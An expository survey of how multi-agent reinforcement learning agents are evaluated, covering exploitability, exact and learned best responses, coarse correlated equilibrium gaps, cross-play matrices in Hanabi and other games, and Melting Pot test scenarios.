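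Shoham and colleagues had proposed their own requirements. The evaluator names a class of target opponents, and the algorithm must earn close to the maximum against any of them, earn close to what it could guarantee itself against anyone else, and do well against a copy of itself. In the demand game, if the target class is opponents who always make the same demand, the algorithm must learn to demand 7 from an opponent who demands 3, 5 from one who demands 5, and 3 from one who demands 7. It must also average about 3 against any other opponent and avoid a deadlock with its copy.

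## Measuring how much a trained agent could gain by deviating

To measure regret, an evaluator must find a best response for each player while holding the other players' policies fixed. In small games, a program can calculate that best response exactly. In large games, researchers train another agent to search for it, and the result may greatly underestimate how much the player could gain.

### Exact best responses

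Kuhn poker, one of the standard test games, has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card, then play a single round in which a player can bet one more chip. Leduc poker has six cards, two betting rounds and a shared card that appears in the second. Players can't see each other's cards, so they can't tell some situations apart. An information set is a group of situations that look the same to the player whose turn it is. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets and Leduc poker has 936.

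To find player 1's best response, the program goes down the game tree with player 2's policy fixed, weighting each situation by the product of the probabilities of the deal and of player 2's actions. It then works backwards from the end of the game. At each of player 1's information sets, it adds up the weighted payoffs of each action, keeps the action with the highest total, and carries that total up to the previous decision. The result at the top of the tree is the most player 1 could earn, and subtracting what player 1 actually earns gives the regret. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), a paper on counter-strategies, points out that a single backward pass is enough because the opponent's policy never changes.

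For example, suppose player 1 has the queen, passes, and then faces a bet. Player 2 always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack half the time, so player 2 has the king two times out of three. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, which averages −2/3. Folding loses 1, so the best response is to call. The program has to pick the same action against the jack and the king. If it called only against the jack, it would be using information that player 1 doesn't have, and it would overestimate the regret.

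One step earlier, passing with the queen is worth −1/4, counting the hands where player 2 has the jack and doesn't bluff. Betting is worth −1/2 if player 2 calls with the king and folds the jack, so player 1 should pass. In equilibrium, player 2 bluffs with the jack only a third of the time, and passing is worth −1/3. Player 2 therefore wins a twelfth of a chip less on average by bluffing too often when player 1 has the queen.

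Papers report regret on different scales. SumRegret adds up the players' regrets, but many papers report the average and call it exploitability. *StratFormer* (2026), which trains agents to exploit their opponents in Leduc poker, halves the sum, while Ganzfried uses the largest single regret. So an exploitability of 0.1 in one paper may be a SumRegret of 0.2 in another.

Computing an exact best response can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in matches. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a Leduc agent with a standard policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy directly towards higher reward. The agent lost 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium player. An exact best response would have won 2.39 per game against it, slightly more than the 2.37 a best response would win against a random player. The near-equilibrium player did not adjust its play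 to exploit the agent, so the matches greatly understated how much the agent could lose.

### Exact evaluation in larger games

Exact calculation is barely feasible in two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and Timbers and colleagues note that it takes a great deal of engineering. Papers that propose learning algorithms have mostly reported exact values for much smaller games, such as Leduc poker. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) lists such papers, and the largest game with an exact value had 24,576 information sets. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues wrote fast code to compute exact values for five games with 6 to 27 million information sets. One is a version of Liar's Dice, and the others are versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex in which players can't see each other's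 moves.

Their code avoids storing the whole game tree. It turns player 1's policy into a vector $x$, which lists how likely player 1's own choices are to produce each sequence of player 1's moves, and does the same for player 2 with a vector $y$. Player 1's expected payoff is then $x^\top A y$ for a fixed matrix $A$, and

$$\mathrm{SumRegret}(x,y) = \max_{\hat{x}}\, \hat{x}^\top A y \;-\; \min_{\hat{y}}\, x^\top A \hat{y}.$$

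Once the program has computed $Ay$, it can find the best $\hat{x}$ with a backward pass over player 1's information sets alone. This representation is roughly a thousand times smaller than the tree, and an evaluation takes 30 to 90 seconds.

Rudolph and colleagues used it to compare seven algorithms in 7,000 training runs, which took over 345,000 CPU hours. For each game and algorithm, they tried 50 hyperparameter settings with three seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds to avoid counting lucky first results. Three general-purpose policy-gradient methods, including PPO, did best and were roughly equal. The other four, designed for games with hidden information, did not beat them. One of these, PSRO, builds a population of policies by repeatedly training best responses. In the four board games, its median hyperparameter setting had an exploitability of about 0.99 or more,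 where 1 means that a best response always wins.

Earlier papers had mostly used PPO as a weak baseline. One likely reason for its weak results is a low entropy coefficient, the setting that controls how much a policy is rewarded for staying random. The best average results came from values between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular code libraries default to 0.01 or less. The study is strong evidence about the implementations it tested at 10 million training steps, but it included only one method from each older family, and four of its five games are similar.

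Results from Leduc poker may not carry over to games of this size. Rudolph and colleagues note that doing well in a small game requires very precise probabilities in a few recurring situations, while a large game requires reasonable play in situations the agent has never seen. For example, in *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the update rule of R-NaD, one of the four specialised methods, with PPO's. The change could increase exploitability in Kuhn and Leduc poker, but it reduced exploitability substantially in larger games.

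Exact exploitability can also guide an automated search for better algorithms. The usual solver for small poker games is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which adjusts the policy at each information set according to how much better each action would have done. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had a language model rewrite CFR's code repeatedly and selected versions with low exploitability on four training games. The resulting algorithm had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games, including poker games with three and four players. A version reduced to three core ideas had about six times higher exploitability on a typical training game but about a quarter lower on a typical test game, because much of the discarded code had helped only on the training games.

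In a later study, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, the same group (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) evolved programs that search ahead during play. They selected programs by their results in matches and used exploitability as an independent check. The best version had an exploitability of 0.91 in Leduc poker, compared with about 2.37 for random play. Adding an evolved component that guesses the opponent's hidden cards from the opponent's actions raised its exploitability to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. According to the researchers, this happens because a worst-case opponent can act in ways that make the guesses wrong.

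### Training an exploiter

When a game is too large for an exact calculation, the evaluator freezes the trained agents, replaces one of them with a new agent, and trains the newcomer to earn as much as possible. This is an ordinary single-agent problem because nobody else is learning. If $b_i$ is the policy that the newcomer learns in player $i$'s place, its gain satisfies

$$u_i(b_i, \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi) = \mathrm{Regret}_i(\pi).$$

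So the gain found by the newcomer, usually called an exploiter, is a lower bound on regret. Barring sampling error in the matches, a large gain proves that the joint policy is far from equilibrium. A small gain may mean that the policy is close to equilibrium or that the exploiter learned badly.

Measured exploitability can rank agents wrongly even when every target gets the same exploiter budget. Suppose one agent's true exploitability is 0.5 and the exploiter finds 40 percent of it, while another's is 0.3 and the exploiter finds 90 percent. The measured values are 0.20 and 0.27, so the more exploitable agent looks less exploitable. An algorithm could also improve its score by producing agents that are just as exploitable but harder for the exploiter to learn against.

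Local best response, a 2017 method for poker, was an early substitute for training. It looks only a few moves ahead and then relies on a hand-written rule. It exposed serious weaknesses in several winners of the annual computer poker competition. But Timbers and colleagues noticed that it sometimes won less when it could choose among more bet sizes, which is impossible for a true best response. They replaced the hand-written rule with a learned one and tested both methods on simple strategies in a version of no-limit poker, where the exact answers are known. Against a player who acts at random, the learned exploiter found 98.9 percent of the true value and local best response found 64.6 percent. Against a player who always calls, the learned exploiter found 69 percent and local best response, whose hand-written rule assumes that the opponent will keep calling, found 99.1 percent.

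In these results, the shortfall depends on both the exploiter and its target, so a simple correction, such as adding 10 percent to every estimate, would not work. A learned exploiter can still show how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. The two programs differ in how much training an exploiter needs to beat them.

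Around the same time, researchers were also using best responses in training. In *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019), Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues improved each player's policy directly against its worst-case opponent and proved that exploitability then goes to zero in two-player zero-sum games.

Recent papers take more precautions with exploiters. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains ten exploiters with different seeds and reports the highest gain, since each gain is a lower bound and the highest is the tightest. It also counts a search as failed if the exploiter earns less than the policy it replaced, because the exploiter could always have copied that policy. None of the paper's main results failed this check, but an exploiter can pass it and still miss most of the possible gain. The highest of ten noisy averages also tends to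 be too high, so researchers should re-estimate the winning exploiter's gain on new matches before reporting it.

Calibration is more informative. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of takeover auctions, tests its exploiters in smaller auctions where exploitability can be computed exactly. The targets mix an equilibrium strategy with random bidding in different proportions, and the estimates stay close to the exact values. Below about 0.01, however, the method can't distinguish a weakness from sampling noise. A reading of 0.000 in the large auction means only that exploitability is probably below about 0.01, and the paper says that it is "not a Nash certificate". The calibration targets are also a fairly easy test, because random bids create mistakes everywhere, whereas a trained network may have one serious weakness in a situation that an exploiter rarely reaches.

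Yu and colleagues used both exact and learned methods to evaluate NashPG, a policy-gradient method that penalises an agent for moving away from a reference policy and periodically updates that reference. In Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and two of the hidden-move board games, they calculated exploitability exactly, and NashPG matched or beat the other methods they tested. In Liar's Dice with five dice, Battleship and two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each of which has more than $10^{20}$ information sets, they trained PPO exploiters for 10,000 updates, while the agents under test had trained for up to 250,000. They also ran 1,024-game matches between NashPG and each rival, with five seeds. The table shows NashPG's average payoff, plus or minus one standard deviation across seeds. MMD is another policy-gradient method, and NFSP trains best responses to an average of past play.

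| Game | Against MMD | Against NFSP | Against PSRO | Against R-NaD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.008 ± 0.035 | 0.119 ± 0.050 | 0.153 ± 0.046 | 0.163 ± 0.041 |
| Hold'em | 0.111 ± 0.023 | 0.163 ± 0.012 | 0.149 ± 0.015 | 0.104 ± 0.064 |
| Battleship | 0.004 ± 0.007 | 0.174 ± 0.017 | 0.092 ± 0.008 | 0.107 ± 0.008 |

NashPG clearly beat MMD only in hold'em. The methods ranked in broadly the same order in these matches as they did by learned exploitability, which Yu and colleagues take as some evidence that the exploiters were informative. This seems fair for the ranking, but it doesn't show that the exploitability figures are accurate, because the exploiters and the rival agents may all have failed to exploit the same weaknesses.

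### More players and mixed interests

The same procedure works with any number of players and any payoffs. The evaluator finds a best response for each player in turn and adds up the gains. Li and Wellman, for instance, used regret to tune algorithms for a negotiation game.

How well algorithms reduce the gain from deviating depends on the game. CFR converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but it has no such guarantee with three players. When Ganzfried ran it on three-player Kuhn poker with five cards, the largest regret fell quickly for several hundred iterations and then rose considerably, so the result depended on when he measured it. Ganzfried's own method reached a largest regret of 0.0016 when it minimised the sum of regrets, compared with 0.0236 when it minimised the largest regret directly, because the sum changes more smoothly.

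When agents' interests only partly conflict, an exploiter's gain no longer measures how badly its target can do. It does in a two-player zero-sum game, because whatever the exploiter gains, the target loses. In the demand game, it is an equilibrium for both players to demand 5, yet if one player demands 7 instead, the other gets nothing. An exploiter would never learn to do this, because it would get nothing too.

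To find the worst case, an evaluator must train an adversary to minimise the target's reward, regardless of the adversary's own reward. This is a valid test, but it answers a different question and may be too pessimistic, since few real opponents would accept large losses to hurt someone else. Neither test measures how the target would do with an agent from another training run, which may have settled on a different equilibrium.

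If the best responses are exact or nearly so, a small SumRegret for a fixed group of agents means that no single owner can gain much by retraining an agent while the others stay the same. It doesn't rule out a gain for two owners who change their agents together.

### Regret against a coarse correlated equilibrium

Since Nash equilibria of general-sum games are so hard to compute, some researchers aim for coarse correlated equilibria instead. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) gives this reason, and adds that players can reach one efficiently by learning independently. The corresponding measure is the coarse correlated equilibrium gap. For a joint distribution $\sigma$ over everyone's policies, player $i$'s gain from leaving is

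$$g_i(\sigma) = \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma),$$

where $\sigma_{-i}$ is the distribution of the other players' policies. If no $g_i$ is positive, $\sigma$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If the players also randomise independently, $g_i$ is the ordinary regret, and the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

*Incentivize without Bonus* (2025) averages these gains over the players and uses the same formula for both kinds of equilibrium. Averaging is harmless for Nash equilibrium, because regret is never negative. But under a correlated plan, a player may do strictly worse by leaving, which makes $g_i$ negative. If one player would gain 0.3 by leaving and another would lose 0.3, the average is zero, which hides the first player's incentive to leave. Reporting the largest gain instead of the average avoids this problem.

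An evaluator can measure the gap for a learning algorithm by saving every player's policy after each round of training. The joint plan is to draw one round at random and have everyone use their policy from that round. A player who deviates must choose a policy without knowing which round was drawn. The evaluator can calculate the best such policy exactly in a small game, or train an exploiter against opponents whose policies come from a newly drawn round each episode. The exploiter again gives only a lower bound on the gap.

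All the agents have to play from the same training round. Suppose the two friends choosing between opera and football went together to each place in alternate rounds of training. Each earns 2 for meeting at their favourite place, 1 for meeting at the other, and 0 if they don't meet. If a shared coin flip picks the round, they always meet and earn 1.5 each on average. Either would average only 1 by always going to their favourite place, so neither gains by deviating. But if each friend picks a round separately, they meet only half the time and average 0.75 each, so either could gain 0.25 by always going to their favourite place. A gap measured on the joint plan is therefore a poor guide to what agents could gain by deviating when an operator runs them separately.

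Some papers also prove that the gap shrinks during training. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) gives a bound that falls roughly as $\log T / T$ after $T$ rounds, but its constant is large. With two players, two actions each and episodes of ten steps, the bound doesn't fall below 1 until well after 18 million rounds. The actual gap may be far smaller, so it is worth measuring.

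Even a gap of zero shows only that no player would gain by rejecting the plan before hearing their part in it, as in the rock-paper-scissors scheme where both players are told to make the same move. Ruling out later departures requires a correlated equilibrium, which meets the stricter condition that no player gains by departing from any particular instruction. Garrido-Merchán warns that people often say self-play between no-regret learners reaches correlated equilibria, when it reaches only coarse correlated equilibria.

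The plan also depends on who takes part. If a newcomer who can't see the coin replaces one of the two friends and always goes to the football, the other friend will still follow the coin and miss the newcomer half the time.

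## Pairing agents from separate training runs

Total reward is easier to interpret when all agents share one reward, because nobody has to weigh one player's payoff against another's and the agents agree about which outcomes are better. Unlike a single agent's score, though, team return depends on which agents are paired. Researchers have usually measured it on agents that trained together, but agents from two runs of the same algorithm can do far worse with each other than with their own partners.

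### Team return in cooperative tasks

Team return can distinguish between outcomes that are equally close to equilibrium. In the climbing game, a standard test, two agents each choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff. The best pair of actions gives each agent 11, but if one agent switches to the wrong action, both get −30. A safer pair gives each agent 7, and neither can do better by changing only its own action. Both pairs are equilibria, so their distance to equilibrium is zero, but the first has a higher team return.

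*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks, including this game, with five seeds each. It reported each algorithm's average return at its best point in training and its average over all of training, which is higher for algorithms that learn quickly. Algorithms that can't reuse old data got ten times as many training steps as those that can. The final experiments took almost 139,000 CPU hours.

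Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Published scores for QMIX, the most popular algorithm, differed widely on the same maps of a StarCraft benchmark, even when the papers used the same game version and training length. The choice of maps could also affect which algorithm did better. QMIX beat a simpler algorithm called VDN on a set of 14 maps. On six of those maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), there was no difference in performance, and VDN learned faster.

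Gorsane and colleagues proposed a standard protocol with ten training runs per algorithm and 32 test episodes every 10,000 steps. The best policy from training then plays another 320 episodes, which reduces the effect of selecting a policy for a lucky result. The protocol summarizes results across tasks using interquartile means and bootstrap intervals, as in single-agent work. One weakness is that an algorithm's score depends on which others it is compared with, because the protocol rescales each task so that the lowest return among the algorithms becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If two algorithms earn 10 and 12, they score 0 and 1. Adding a third algorithm that earns nothing raises the first one's score to 0.83, although its agents play as before.

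The number of training runs per method still varies between papers. *GARDEN* (2026), a paper on designing rewards for cooperative agents, uses ten seeds for each reward it compares. *TANDEM* (2026) trains one policy per method and tests it in 100 new environments, so its statistical tests apply only to those policies.

More seeds would not fix a different omission. Even with ten runs, each agent plays only with the partners from its own run.

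### The cross-play matrix

To find out how agents do with partners from other runs, a researcher trains the same algorithm $S$ times, changing only the seed. In a two-player game, run $i$ produces a policy $\pi_1^{(i)}$ for player 1 and a policy $\pi_2^{(i)}$ for player 2. Player 1 from every run then plays with player 2 from every run, with no further learning, and the average returns $J$ fill an $S \times S$ table, the cross-play matrix. The diagonal holds the agents that trained together, and all the other entries hold agents that have never met. The self-play score is the mean of the diagonal and the cross-play score is the mean of the rest:

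$$\mathrm{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i J\big(\pi_1^{(i)}, \pi_2^{(i)}\big), \qquad \mathrm{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} J\big(\pi_1^{(i)}, \pi_2^{(j)}\big).$$

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a small game in which self-play and cross-play scores rank two algorithms in opposite orders. Two agents each choose action 1, 2 or 3. They earn 2 if both choose 1 or both choose 2, and −2 if one chooses 1 and the other chooses 2. If either chooses 3, they earn 1. An algorithm that maximises team return learns to play 1 in some runs and 2 in others. Its self-play score is 2, but if the two conventions are equally common, its average cross-play score over many runs is 0. An algorithm that always learns action 3 scores 1 on both measures.

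Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) made an early measurement of this kind in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They called the effect joint-policy correlation, because agents that learn together adapt to each other's habits. Their measure is the share of reward lost with an unfamiliar partner, $(\mathrm{SP} - \mathrm{XP})/\mathrm{SP}$. They used three grid games in which agents see only part of the map. In laser tag, an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam, which sends the target to a new starting position. In gathering, agents collect apples, and in pathfind, both earn a reward when both have reached their destinations. Each score is the sum of the two players' rewards.

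| Game | Trained together | Trained separately | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% |

Gathering and pathfind require little coordination, which probably explains why changing partners made little difference. Lanctot and colleagues then trained agents against a mixture of policies instead of a single partner. On the largest laser tag map, these agents earned 18.72 with their training partners, slightly less than the earlier agents had. With unfamiliar partners they earned 15.90, compared with 5.71 for the earlier agents.

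The percentages depend on where the reward scale starts. If every laser tag player received 50 extra points for taking part, the loss on the smallest map would still be 10.41 points, but the percentage loss would be 8 instead of 34. The points are also hard to interpret because laser tag is partly competitive. A low total could mean that agents from different runs fail to find each other, or that they are better at avoiding each other's beams.

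### Hanabi and other-play

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, is the best-known test of cross-play. Players see everyone's cards except their own and score up to 25 points by playing the cards of each colour in numerical order. They have a limited supply of hints, each identifying another player's cards of one colour or rank. Skilled partners also give hints extra meanings by convention, and separately trained agents misread each other's hints when their conventions differ.

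In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 two-player teams with each of four methods, using three seeds for each of four network designs. They then had every pair play 10,000 games. They started from SAD, a strong self-play method. In some versions, agents also learned to predict which of their own cards were playable, and some versions used a new training method called other-play.

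| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are within 0.2 points of each other, so team return alone would have shown almost no difference. In one SAD pairing, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took this as an instruction to play the second card.

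Other-play prevents many such misunderstandings by exploiting symmetries, which are ways of renaming parts of a game without changing it. Swapping red and blue throughout Hanabi, for instance, leaves the rules and scores the same. If $\Phi$ is the set of all such renamings, other-play looks for the joint policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J\big(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2)\big),$$

where $\phi(\pi_2)$ is player 2's policy after renaming. In practice, each agent sees the colours shuffled differently in every training game. A convention that gives red a special meaning then fails during training, because the partner may see those cards as green.

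Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained with self-play settle on one of the nine, but agents from two separate runs pick the same one only a ninth of the time, so their average reward is about 0.11. Agents trained with other-play treat the nine as interchangeable and choose the tenth, so they get 0.9 with a partner from any other-play run.

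In Hanabi, other-play removes only the conventions that depend on particular colours. The worst partner in the second row of the table used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", an arbitrary convention that shuffling the colours doesn't remove. The gap also depends on how much the training runs differ. The simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly under other-play, and the larger ones did worse. An earlier self-play agent scored 20.99 in cross-play with partners that differed from it only in seed. Adding players also makes coordination harder. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, other-play agents scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in teams drawn from three different runs.

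Other-play also needs a list of the game's symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) has agents learn useful renamings for themselves. Applying these renamings to agents after training improved coordination in every population the paper considered.

### What can designers agree on beforehand?

Cross-play between seeds is a substitute for a more realistic situation, in which different people build agents that later have to work together. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) formalizes one version of this situation as the label-free coordination game, in which the players are designers and their strategies are learning algorithms. Each designer receives a copy of the same cooperative task with its states, actions and observations renumbered at random, trains a whole team on that copy, and keeps one agent. The chosen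 agents then play together in the original task, and every designer receives the team return. Designers can agree on an algorithm, but a rule such as "always pull lever 1" is useless because lever 1 may be a different lever in each copy.

Treutlein and colleagues proved that other-play can fail even in a game that seems to suit it. Two agents choose between two levers in each of two rounds, earning 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Each sees the other's first choice before the second round. Without labels to rely on, they choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again. Both plans earn 0.5 on average, so other-play can select either. But if one agent repeats after a match and the other switches, they always fail to match in the second round, and they average −0.5.

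Treutlein and colleagues proposed running other-play several times, scoring each resulting policy with a fixed random function that the designers share, and keeping the highest-scoring policy. They proved that a version of this method is optimal in the label-free game, but concluded that this result counts against their definition of the problem, because sharing an arbitrary tie-breaking function is much like sharing an arbitrary convention. They suggested that designers should be free to share general ideas but not seeds, parameters or code, and admitted that this boundary is vague.

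In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences in code affect cross-play scores. They made 22 implementations of other-play by changing details such as the network type and learning-rate schedule, and trained eight seeds of each in Yokai, a cooperative environment proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. After discarding 11 implementations with poor self-play scores, they found an average cross-play score of 4.89 within an implementation and 4.85 between implementations, with overlapping 95 percent intervals. This gives some support to the usual practice of changing only the seed, but it comes from one game and one method, and a single research group chose all the variations.

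Forkel and colleagues found that tuning the entropy coefficient, which sets the reward for randomness during training, can achieve much of what specialised methods do. They proved that in a fully cooperative game, when policies have a separate adjustable probability for every choice, a large enough reward for randomness makes idealised policy-gradient training reach the same joint policy from any starting point. Agents from different runs are then fully compatible. To recover some of the return lost to randomness, the researchers had the trained agents always take their most likely action. With this change and an entropy coefficient of 0.05, ordinary PPO beat all earlier specialised methods when agents trained from different seeds played Hanabi together. Rudolph and colleagues had found that the entropy coefficient also matters a great deal in zero-sum games.

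In Yokai, however, a coefficient high enough to make all the runs agree produced extremely poor policies. A small gap between self-play and cross-play is therefore not enough to show that policies are good, since agents that act at random have no gap either. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) paired driving agents from five seeds in every combination and found little gap to close, with cross-play closely matching self-play.

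### Shared goals with private costs

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each player receives a shared reward minus a private penalty, such as for their own effort. In the paper's simplest example, both players earn 1 if at least one of them works, and each player who works loses 0.4. In one equilibrium, player 1 works and player 2 does nothing. In another, they swap roles.

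Suppose that run A learns the first equilibrium and run B learns the second. The total reward is 1.6 in both. When player 1 from A is paired with player 2 from B, both work and the total is 1.2. In the other pairing, neither works and both get nothing, so the average total in cross-play is 0.6. If player 1 had done the work in every run, cross-play would have matched self-play, but player 2 would still have benefited without working.

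Qu and colleagues found this pattern in a small version of Overcooked, a cooking game. Two agents carry onions to a pot and share a reward of 1 for each pick-up and 10 for each delivery, but each agent loses 0.2 for each move it makes and 2 for a collision. In every pair trained with independent PPO, in which each agent learns from its own reward, one agent ended up avoiding the work. The cross-play matrix looked like a checkerboard, with low scores where two idle agents were paired.

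The researchers' alternative, strategically risk-averse policy optimisation (SRPO), trains each agent with an adversary in its partner's place. The adversary tries to lower the agent's reward but is penalised for behaving differently from the real partner. An agent that leaves all the work to its partner would lose much of its reward if the partner stopped, so it learns to contribute. Qu and colleagues trained 30 runs with each method and paired all of them in a 60 × 60 matrix. In Overcooked, SRPO agents received higher rewards than PPO agents both with training partners and in cross-play, and free-riding disappeared once risk aversion was set high enough.

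Qu and colleagues repeated the design in Tag, where two agents chase a third, with 100 episodes for each pair of chasers. When paired with their training partners, SRPO agents earned slightly less than PPO agents, but their reward barely changed with new partners, while the PPO agents' reward fell sharply. In a third test, small language models debated school mathematics problems, and a problem counted as solved only if both models answered correctly. A 0.6-billion-parameter model and a 4-billion-parameter model from separate runs solved 84.8 percent with SRPO and 71.1 percent with PPO. For the other five pairs of models, SRPO's gain over PPO was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. These results have no error bars, so the smaller gains may be noise.

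They also report that raising the entropy coefficient did not solve the problem in Overcooked or Tag, whereas Forkel and colleagues had found that it helped in Overcooked. The two studies used different versions of Overcooked. Forkel and colleagues' proof assumes a fully shared reward, and private movement costs break that assumption. The chasers in Tag do share their reward for catching the runner, so the coefficient there may still have been too low.

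### Reading the matrix when interests conflict

In a fully cooperative game, a poor cross-play result is bad for everyone, and the remedy is to make the runs more compatible. In a general-sum game, the same drop in total reward can have several causes. The agents may have learned different conventions, though each agent would do equally well under either. They may have learned equilibria that favour different players, as when agents from two runs of the demand game both demand 7. Or one agent may be exploiting the other.

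The table below shows an invented example of each. Every entry gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

| Cause | Run A with itself | Run B with itself | Player 1 from A, player 2 from B | Player 1 from B, player 2 from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different conventions | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Bargaining clash | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Exploitation | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, −3 | −3, 5 |

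In all three cases, the average total reward is 6 in self-play and 2 in cross-play, so the proportional loss is 67 percent. Separate averages for each player don't distinguish the cases either, because both players average 3 in self-play and 1 in cross-play each time.

The individual entries do distinguish the three cases. An evaluator should therefore keep a separate matrix for each player's payoffs and start with the diagonals. If different runs favour different players, as in the second row, a bargaining clash is likely. The evaluator should also keep the two ways of pairing any two runs separate, because one may match two demanding agents and the other two modest ones. Wolski and colleagues average the two to get a cross-play score for each pair of runs. This is harmless when the agents share a reward, but would hide the difference here.

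The next step is to compare each agent's payoff with what it earned alongside its training partner. In the exploitation row, agents from run A gain 2 when paired with an unfamiliar partner, and agents from run B lose 6. Averaging the changes across all the agents from one run shows this. A gain for one side does not prove exploitation, though, since an agent may profit by accident when its partner misreads a signal. Hu and colleagues looked for conventions by counting how agents responded to each of their partner's actions. The same method could show, for example, whether two negotiators misunderstand each other's offers or understand and refuse them.

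These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Shuffling colours can remove an arbitrary convention, but it can't determine who should get the larger share. In the game where one friend prefers the opera and the other prefers football, swapping both the friends and the venues leaves the game unchanged. Policies that respect this symmetry must give each friend the same chance of choosing their own favourite. If the friends choose independently, they can average at most 0.75 each, which is less than the 1 that even the less fortunate friend gets when they always meet at the same place. Treutlein and colleagues mention that players may prefer different equilibria, but they analyse only shared rewards.

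A high cross-play score relative to self-play can also be misleading. If every run produces agents that always defect in the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets a payoff of 1 with any partner, so the self-play and cross-play scores are equal even though both players would do better by cooperating. The level of each player's payoff therefore matters as well as the difference between self-play and cross-play.

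Finally, the matrix contains less evidence than its number of entries suggests. Eight runs give 56 off-diagonal entries, but three weak runs affect 36 of them. Wolski and colleagues calculate their intervals from pairings in which each seed appears only once per implementation. Another option is to resample whole runs, as Li and Wellman do, without counting two copies of the same run as separate runs. Neither method can reveal a convention that no run learned. If a convention arises in one run out of ten, the chance of missing it is 59 percent with five runs, 35 percent with ten, and 4 percent with thirty.

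## Testing with partners and opponents not seen in training

Cross-play between training runs pairs agents only with partners trained by the same algorithm. If no run learns to free-ride or retaliate, the results don't show how the agents would cope with a player that does. An evaluator can test this by building a fixed set of other players in advance, placing the trained agents among them, and scoring only the trained agents. The score then depends on which players the evaluator built and how much weight each test gets.

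### Melting Pot

The best-known test of this kind is DeepMind's Melting Pot, introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021). Each test scenario combines a substrate, which is the game itself, including its map, objects and rules, with a background population of ready-made bots that take some of the places in the game. The agents under test, called focal agents, take the other places. They can practise in the substrate without limit beforehand, but not with the bots, and they do not learn during the test.

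In the substrate Clean Up, for example, seven players earn reward by eating apples. The apples stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty, but cleaning the river earns no reward, so each player does better by leaving the cleaning to others. One scenario puts focal agents among bots that clean unprompted. Another adds free-riding bots to a group of mostly focal agents, and several use bots that clean only if somebody else does.

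The main score is the focal per-capita return. In a game with $N$ players, $m$ of them focal, it is

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N)\big],$$

where $R_i$ is player $i$'s return and $c_i$ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a bot. Each focal player's policy is a random draw from the trained agents, and each bot's policy is a random draw from the background population. The bots' own returns do not enter the score.

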